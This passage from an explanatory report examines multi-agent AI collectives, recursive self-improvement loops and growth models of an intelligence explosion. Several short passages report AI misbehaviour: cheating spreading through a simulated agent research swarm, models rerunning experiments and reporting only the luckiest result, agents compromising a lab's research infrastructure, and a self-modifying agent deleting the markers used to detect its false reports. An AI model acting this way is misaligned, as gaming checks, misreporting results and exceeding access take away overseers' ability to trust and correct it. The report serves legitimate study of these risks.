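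The members may come to form something that acts like an individual, whether a manager or a market coordinates them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. A voting problem they discuss helps to explain this. Suppose three agents have agreed to release a program only if it is both safe and useful. The first thinks it is both, the second only safe, and the third only useful. Two of the three believe it is safe and two believe it is useful, but two oppose releasing it. To be consistent, the group has to adopt at least one view that most of its members reject.

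Genewein and colleagues suggest that fully automated companies could become group agents and solve problems that no single member could solve. If so, measuring progress by testing individual agents could miss the group's abilities.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of eight agents usually uses far more compute than one agent, so it isn't surprising when the team does better. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a useful control, in which eight agents attempt a task without communicating and the same model then reads all eight attempts and submits one. If an organised team of eight does better than this control, coordination is probably the reason.

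Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a larger comparison at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents directed by a manager, agents discussing the task with each other, and agents with both a manager and discussion. Teams and single agents had the same total number of working steps. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent.

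| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and team types, working in a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

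The extremes reflect how easily the work can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third considers the effects on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team with a manager assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting agent was needed, and the other two used up part of the budget.

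Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is very approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. If the threshold is roughly right, a better AI model makes teams less useful for any particular task, but also makes new, harder tasks possible where a team is worth using.

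The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. "Error amplification", an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, was highest for agents that worked separately, at 17.2 compared with 4.4 for teams with a manager. But the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The study has several limits. The teams had at most four agents, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six sets contained only 20 tasks. It is good evidence that a team is not automatically better, but it provides little evidence about teams of thousands.

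Other research points to similar weaknesses. Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways agent teams fail, grouped into poor task specification, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that developers of customer-facing agents should have to show that a team works better than a single agent before choosing the team. However, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites an Anthropic research system in which a team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Epoch AI expects models to get better at teamwork as developers train them for it instead of assigning them fixed roles.

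### What another agent adds

The philosopher Toby Ord treats groups of agents, or "swarms", as a new form of test-time compute. In one of his examples, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 475*, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time. On this view, people use swarms mainly to save time.

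Ord summarises the returns with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth as much as giving one agent 10^λ times as many tokens. That multiple is between three and five, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists find similar diminishing returns in human research and call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The table extends the rule to larger groups.

| Number of agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
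|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times |
| 1,000,000 | 700 to 16,000 times |

If the population grew 25-fold in a year and all the agents worked on one problem, the group would be worth five to nine times as much under this rule, which is still very fast growth.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how many agents a superintelligence might need. By the standard used here, an ASI must outperform, for example, 30,000 human experts while working about ten times as fast. Suppose that each agent is as good and as fast as one expert, and that the same exponent applies to people and agents. The AI group would then have to be 27 to 125 times as large as the human group to work ten times as fast, or about 800,000 to 3.7 million agents. A population of 100,000 agents growing 25-fold a year would reach that size in little more than a year. If the agents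 thought faster than people, fewer would be enough.

This calculation is speculative, because nobody has measured the exponent anywhere near a million agents, and a power law can't hold forever if part of the task can't be split. If 5% of the work can't be split, the speed-up can't exceed 20 times, however many agents there are. Still, the calculation suggests that diminishing returns alone would not rule out this route, provided the agents begin at expert level and the problem divides well.

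A single agent often makes better use of the same number of tokens than a collective does. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of using more compute on programming-contest problems. Repeatedly checking and improving one answer beat generating separate answers at every token budget. Generating answers in parallel took less time, and the best results came from combining the two methods, with up to 16 parallel attempts, each improved over 16 rounds.

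*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out to many. The better choice depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with extra compute. Splitting the budget over several agents sacrifices a lot of performance while a single agent is still improving quickly, but may work better once its progress flattens.

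Returns from adding agents can diminish more slowly when the agents communicate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 0.64% when the agents worked separately and by 1.27% when they worked in teams. With 100 agents, several teams of intermediate size did better than 100 separate agents or one big team, since they combined the benefits of cooperation with those of independent attempts. Teams built from a small open model with 27 billion parameters also overtook a leading OpenAI model at equal cost.

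A collective's performance also depends on how its agents communicate. In a debate, every agent usually reads everything the others write, so each new member adds to everyone's reading. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests a shared store that agents search when they need something. With about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents using the store answered 79.8% of a set of web research questions correctly, versus 73.0% for eight debating agents. Each agent used its research tools 80 times per question, down from 134 when working alone, because it could build on what others had found.

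*AIRA_2* (2026) tried to predict such returns for agents that do AI research, using teams of one to eight that worked for up to 72 hours. Its formula has diminishing returns to both agents and time, but the researchers chose it to have that property, so the fit isn't independent evidence that returns diminish.

### The largest teams

The clearest test of a very large team comes from Microsoft Research. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild complex programs from scratch, without internet access. The tasks were the five hardest from a set of 200, and included rebuilding the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. Each new program's score was the share of automatic tests it passed.

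The agents had no manager, and all received the same instructions apart from their identification numbers. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a piece of work, completed and tested it, merged it into the shared program, and then looked for more work.

| Number of agents | Average over five programs | pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
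| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the number of agents added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. The comparison holds time constant, so a thousand agents working for six hours use roughly a thousand times as much compute as one. A single agent might also have improved with more time.

Speed shows a similar pattern. A team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the pandoc tests by the 30-minute check, while a team of eight first did so at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, a somewhat worse return than Ord's range. The checks were half an hour apart, so the true speed-up could be quite different.

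The agents' organisation changed as the teams grew. Eight agents agreed on how their components would connect and then built them separately. In a team of 32, several agents approved a contribution, but when another found a case where it failed, they withdrew their approval until its author had fixed it. In teams of 128, some agents became regular reviewers, and the teams developed a standard procedure for merging work. Among 1,024 agents, several specialised in integration, so when one's attempt failed, the others could take over.

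Adding agents doesn't help if there isn't enough work for them. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising groups of 64 and 256 agents scored almost the same for quality (0.964 and 0.967). In the larger group, about 45% of the agents chose to stay idle.

OpenAI used an even larger swarm, of about 10,000 agents, on a longstanding mathematics problem, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). VentureBeat, which Davenport cites, reported that the agents solved it but that OpenAI could not rule out some benefit from a researcher's private data. Without a smaller group working on the same problem for comparison, it is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed.

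Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will increase AI capabilities dramatically. The results so far support that doubt if capabilities are measured by how difficult a task a group can do with a given amount of compute, but they support it less if the deadline is fixed and compute is plentiful. A group that does ten years of expert work in one year would meet the standard for superintelligence even if it used compute very inefficiently.

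### Copies of one model

Human groups benefit from having members with different knowledge and habits of thought. Copies of one model have the same training, so a large group of them might repeat the same ideas. How much such a group can gain is an open question, according to Genewein and colleagues. They also observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because it comes only from different instructions, and that groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

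Some evidence supports the objection. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams built from one model improved up to a certain size and then got worse, while their token use grew with the square of the number of agents. On logic problems, accuracy fell by about 27% when the number of copies of Llama-3.1-70B rose from one to eight. The model is old by current standards, and logical arguments are hard to divide, so this is a difficult case for a team.

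*AgentFugue* (2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers connected up to eight copies of a Qwen model through a shared hub and gave them difficult web searches. The average agent's performance stopped improving beyond about five copies. But the gap between the best and worst agents remained wide even with eight, which means the copies were still searching in different ways. Choosing or combining their final answers therefore continued to bring gains.

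Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies can begin to differ early on, and their contexts then diverge as they fill with different material. In the Microsoft experiment, agents with the same model and almost identical instructions took on different roles. The agents in Qi and colleagues' market also shared one model, and a team of them outperformed a single agent on several tasks.

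However, copies that follow different paths still share the model's knowledge and blind spots. Voting is especially vulnerable, because these shared gaps cause the correlated errors that make 101 voters equivalent to five independent ones.

This objection applies much less to division of labour. A thousand identical agents can write a thousand different parts of a program without any of them needing an original point of view. Being identical might even help, because any agent can take over another's work. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that copies will find ideas a single copy could never find alone than to doubt that they will finish large projects quickly.

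Developers could add real diversity by combining models from different companies. AgentFugue tested teams that added DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models to Qwen. If agents could learn permanently from experience, copies with different jobs would also become less alike. Both changes would make the group more like a human organisation, but it would lose some of the advantages of having identical members.

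### Cheating in a group

Agents that share results can also spread errors. If one agent puts a false result in a common store, hundreds of others may build on it. Genewein and colleagues warn of members that send misleading information and of "persuasion cascades", in which a belief spreads as one agent convinces the next.

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, bears directly on groups of agents meant to do science. The researchers simulated a conference for AI agents. Cheating spread through the group, and some agents denounced it.

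A case study can't establish how common either behaviour is, but the spread of cheating is a serious problem for the idea that more agents mean more research. If cheating earns more credit than honest work, a larger group may produce more false results. Some agents objected, which suggests that a group of AI agents can catch some of its own misconduct. Accusations help only if other agents can check them, and checking takes compute that the group could have spent on research.

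## How AI can improve AI

Recursive self-improvement, the last of the four routes, is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Agents already do much of the daily work at the largest AI laboratories. How far the loop could take AI beyond human level depends on which parts of the work agents can do and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

### The steps of AI development

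Anthropic rates Claude's involvement in its AI research on a scale from none to full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result, that Claude leads 26% of this work. Leading a task means roughly that Claude does most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share was below 1% in February 2026, and in August Claude still did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude models did the rating, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also averages over steps that AI does very well and steps that it still does poorly.

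People still choose nearly all the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and very little of that output is high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of smaller choices. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A judge model that could see how the session turned out preferred Claude Mythos Preview's (April 2026) suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can often improve on a researcher's bad decision, which is much easier than improving on a good one.

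Agents can design good experiments when they have a score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of them how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

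Without such a score, agents have done much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors then graded the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses but dismissed them after tests on small, often artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws that the graders later found, the agents mostly added caveats.

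In that study, the agents needed no human help with the engineering. Writing code is also the most automated step at the laboratories. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Engineers set the goals and review the changes, and their review has become a bottleneck. Claude also reviews the changes, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

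Agents also run and repair experiments. When an upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments because few people came. Researchers still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

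Judging the results is harder to hand over to AI, partly because agents exaggerate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. The better attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest result. Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still could not match the technique's gain, so carrying out an idea was also difficult.

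AI helps train the next model by writing and filtering examples, scoring answers and adjusting the training code. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. People still decide which models to train and release, and when to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

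Chip design is partly automated, but production limits how quickly better chips become available. Google has used reinforcement learning since about 2020 to arrange the components of its AI chips, and one of its later systems simplified an arithmetic circuit. Engineers still have to verify the design, and a factory then needs months to make the chip. Genewein and colleagues expect physical steps like these to dampen any self-improvement loop.

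### Three channels

All this work can improve later AI in three ways, which Genewein and colleagues compare to genes, culture and the division of labour.

AI can produce better network architectures, training methods, chips and other designs and code. These determine how much ability a system can get from its data and compute. An AI system's code is easy to change and test within hours, whereas people have little power to edit their own genes. Better designs and code could therefore matter much more for AI than genetic change has mattered for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

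AI systems can also pass on knowledge to later systems. A proof, a program or a well-reasoned answer takes effort to produce but little effort to reuse. Developers can add it to the next model's training data, or the model can look it up when needed. People made most of their recent progress in a similar way. A child born today is probably no smarter by nature than one born ten thousand years ago, but can learn from what earlier generations wrote down.

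The third channel is specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. Suppose 100 agents divide their work better and save 20% of their compute. The same compute can now run 125 agents, and a larger group may have room for new specialities that save more. The group would keep growing if every round saved another 20%, but would level off at about 154 agents if each round saved half as much as the one before. Adding agents without such savings requires more compute each time. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this channel will be important for AI.

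### AlphaZero's cycle

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is the clearest example of a system improving through knowledge alone, because its design and learning method stayed the same throughout. Its central neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, reflecting how good the move looks, and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Both outputs are nearly random at the start.

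AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move of its training games. Each simulation followed promising moves a little further ahead and used its neural network to evaluate the position it reached. Moves that led to better evaluations received more of the remaining simulations.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a piece a few turns later, so it runs only 100 simulations on that move, 640 on the second and 60 on the third. The moves' shares of the simulations are 12.5%, 80% and 7.5%. These shares are a better guide than the network's original probabilities because they take into account the moves that follow.

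AlphaZero then played on to the end of the game and trained the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual one. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the share of simulations the search gave that move. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's weights small.) The network learns to predict, without searching, what previously took 800 simulations to find. In the next game the search starts from better guesses, so its 800 simulations can look further ahead and produce better training data.

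AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, gives an idea of how much a network can learn from search. In DeepMind's tests, the finished network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a gap of 400 corresponds to odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of chips, and its rating largely levelled off in the remaining five hours.

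AlphaZero always had a reliable score to learn from, because the rules of the game determine who won. A language model without such a check can score its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). But *CARE* (2026) warns that when the writer and the judge share biases, training can reinforce their errors.

### Loops that write programs

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve prompts Google's Gemini models to modify some of the best programs so far. It then runs and scores each new version, keeps the good ones and repeats the process.

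One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. Another improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. A third made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

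That last result feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, but the feedback is weak. If ten successive versions each shortened training by 1%, they would save less than 10% in total. Each round also takes months because it requires a new Gemini model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own code. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, and that agent examines its own failures and rewrites part of its program. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins the archive even if it is not the best so far, because a mediocre version can later lead to excellent ones.

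After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Scores rose less in control runs where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. But the language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed the same throughout.

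Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the prediction improves and undoes it otherwise. That allows about 100 experiments a night. In one run of about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to train a larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The small model never replaces the agent, so the agent is no better at research afterwards.

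AIDE2 (2026), from the startup Weco, adds an outer loop that changes the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, tests each version on separate benchmarks and keeps those that score better. Kirgis and colleagues list AIDE2 among the cases in which agents beat human experts at a narrow, measurable task.

*CARE* describes a loop for improving customer-service agents already in production. The loop automatically reviews the agents' past work, traces errors to their causes and retrains the model. The new version must pass an evaluation and be approved for release before it serves customers. The paper calls this "human-on-the-loop" because people control the release but do not review each change.

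*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) provides a useful test, under which a loop closes only if it changes part of the system that runs it, such as the system's weights, tools or memory.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Does the loop close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Network weights | Network design, search method, rules | Yes, but only for one game |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs with an automatic score | Search procedure, and Gemini during a run | Weakly, through later Gemini models |
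| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own tools and instructions | Language model, parent selection, tests | Partly |
| autoresearch | A small model's training code | Agent, measure of success, time limit | No |
| AIDE2 | An experimenter's tools and instructions | Benchmarks and the rule for keeping changes | Only if the improved experimenter runs the outer loop |
| CARE | A customer-service model | Success criteria and release checks | Only for customer service |

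A closed loop helps most when it improves the same skill it uses. Better programming helps the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own code, whereas a model that gets better at handling refunds is probably no better at training models.

Every system in the table also depends on a fixed measure of success. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes each such loop as a bet that some signal can replace human judgement, and argues that the quality of the signal limits how much the loop can achieve. Some researchers now use similar loops to improve the signal, for instance by having agents rewrite their own marking criteria. This can raise the limit, but it still requires a way to tell whether the new criteria are better than the old ones.

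### Proof instead of testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-improvement, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Part of the machine does its ordinary job while another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and goal. When the machine finds a proof that making a change now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search, it makes the change.

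The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. It compares each rewrite with searching further so that it doesn't accept a small improvement that would provably prevent a larger one later. If the axioms are true, no rewrite can make the machine worse in expectation.

Genewein and colleagues mention two obstacles. The first is that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself. The second is that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, so the machine would miss some good changes because it couldn't prove they were good. That alone would not make it useless, since it could still make the changes it can prove are good.

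The larger problem is writing the axioms. To prove that a new training method will make a language model more useful, the machine would need an exact description of what people will ask and which answers will help them, and nobody has one. AI's recent success at mathematical proof does not solve this, because the hard part is stating the theorem. For these reasons, nobody runs a Gödel machine on a realistic task.

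Proof can still help with narrower changes. For example, a system could prove that a faster version of a program always gives the same output as the old one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could use such methods to repair critical parts of themselves safely.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs, which makes it practical but fallible. With 200 test problems and a true success rate of 20%, luck alone could make the best of 80 equally good versions look about 7 percentage points better than it is. The machine's gain of 30 points is far too large for such luck to explain, but luck might explain a smaller gain.

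Agents can also cheat on a test. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. A Gödel machine with correct axioms could not accept such a change, but one whose axioms defined honesty as the absence of detected false reports could prove the change was an improvement.

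### Is there a "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that copies of one model lack the variety needed to keep improving. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, objects that people still choose the objectives, select the data and define the training process. On this view, companies are using AI among other tools to improve their products, rather than AI systems improving themselves.

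People disagree about recursive self-improvement partly because they use the term in two ways. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy" when AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, and "hard" when an AI changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. AI laboratories are working towards the easy kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine does a little of the hard kind, but it changes only the program around its language model.

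Genewein and colleagues reply in a footnote that "self" has a purely structural meaning: the improvement process acts on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this reading. The loop can run through agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Good's original argument was also about machines that design better machines, which need not be a single program that edits itself.

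The structural reply seems right about the term. If Claude helps Anthropic train a better Claude, which helps more with the next one, there is a feedback loop whether or not Claude has a self. Pickering's point still matters for speed, because a loop can't run faster than the people in it make decisions. The structural definition is also easy to satisfy. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for more than half a century, and this loop has helped sustain exponential growth in computing power without causing an intelligence explosion.

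## When self-improvement would accelerate and when it would fade

When AI helps to build better AI, the process can speed up, run at a steady pace or gradually fade. It speeds up if each round of improvement adds more research ability than the next round needs. In a standard economic model of research, whether this happens depends on a single number, r. Most estimates of r for software are fairly close to the value that separates speeding up from fading, and the model leaves out several factors that could change the result.

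### The basic model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe technology in general. In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. K is the compute that runs AI researchers. Together they supply an amount of research labour A·K, and software improves at the rate

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · (A·K)^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become four times as efficient, the same research effort now improves it by only half as large a percentage.

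Suppose that K stays fixed. This is reasonable over a short period because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, developers can use better software in their research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Dividing the equation by A then gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = c · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

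Better software supplies more AI researchers, which raises the growth rate, but it also means the easier ideas are gone, which lowers it. Growth speeds up if r = λ/β exceeds 1, where r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.25, doubling that effort makes software about 2.4 times as efficient. That more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of research effort takes less time.

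In the table, software starts at 1 and initially improves at a rate of threefold a year. The columns differ only in λ − β.

| Year | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 55 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 243 | 55 |
| 7 | 2.3 million | 2,187 | 166 |
| 9 | 3 × 10^19 | 19,683 | 430 |

If λ is 0.5, the left column corresponds to a β of 0.4 and the right column to a β of 0.65. The columns would be hard to tell apart after one year, but this fairly small difference in how fast ideas get harder to find leads to a 50-fold gap after five. By then software is improving about 11-fold a year in the left column and 1.8-fold a year in the right.

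### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The exact solution for A is

A = [1 − (λ − β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

where g is the starting growth rate, which is ln 3, or about 1.10, for threefold growth a year. If λ − β is 0.1, the expression in brackets reaches zero when t is 1/(0.1 × 1.10), or about 9.1 years. A is then infinite.

No real system reaches that point, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Growth would slow as software approached an upper limit on its efficiency. If that limit were a million times the starting level, the curve might still be accurate for more than six years, a period that would include most of the possible improvement.

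Ord also argues that this kind of model ignores how long each improvement loop takes. In the left column of the table, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 7% less time than the last. Shortly before the end of year eight, software is doubling every month, and just before it becomes infinite, it is doubling every second. But developers need time to train and test each new system. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this "generation time" shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, improvement can still be extremely fast, but the level of software remains finite at every date. Larger improvements also don't necessarily make the next generation quicker to build. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that the cost of checking new systems may increase.

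Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite. Ord's example is dA/dt = A · log A, which makes A grow as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, A would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating would therefore not be evidence of an approaching mathematical singularity, although the two kinds of growth might have much the same practical consequences.

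### Estimating r

If research effort and software have both been growing at steady rates, then in the model β times the growth rate of software must equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort therefore gives λ/β, which is r.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this method to the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. A self-improvement loop with returns that low would fade quickly.

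Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled more than 20 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That implies an r of about 5, meaning about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. The 18-fold increase is therefore a weaker argument against an explosion than it sounds, because ideas can get much harder to find and still provide the extra research capacity needed to find more.

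For software, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program updated frequently since 2013. They estimated how much less computing it needed over time to play equally well, and found an r of about 0.83. Others have studied AI more directly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), compares how fast efficiency doubled with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) made an estimate from computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made one for vision and one for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these results and adds a new estimate.

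| Estimate | What became more efficient | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Software in several areas | – | 1–4 |

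Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates also share data and methods, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Estimates of r depend on what counts as research effort. For chess, it could be the people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field the narrower group usually grows faster, which gives a lower r. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the staff of leading AI laboratories. But the laboratories' compute for experiments was also growing quickly. If some of the progress came from those experiments, an estimate based only on staff could be too high or too low, depending on which input grew faster.

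Historical data also give much better estimates of r than of λ and β separately. In the US data, productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 66 years of observations provide only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three would. This matters because r determines only whether growth speeds up, while λ − β determines how quickly. With an r of 1.25, software becomes infinite after about nine years if λ is 0.5, but after four and a half if λ is 1.

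The most serious problem may be that past efficiency gains depended on growing compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, scale-independent improvements made training only about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If only these continued after compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1, and the loop would hardly matter.

That is probably too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger training runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist, because no leading laboratory has had to look for them.

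### More researchers and better researchers

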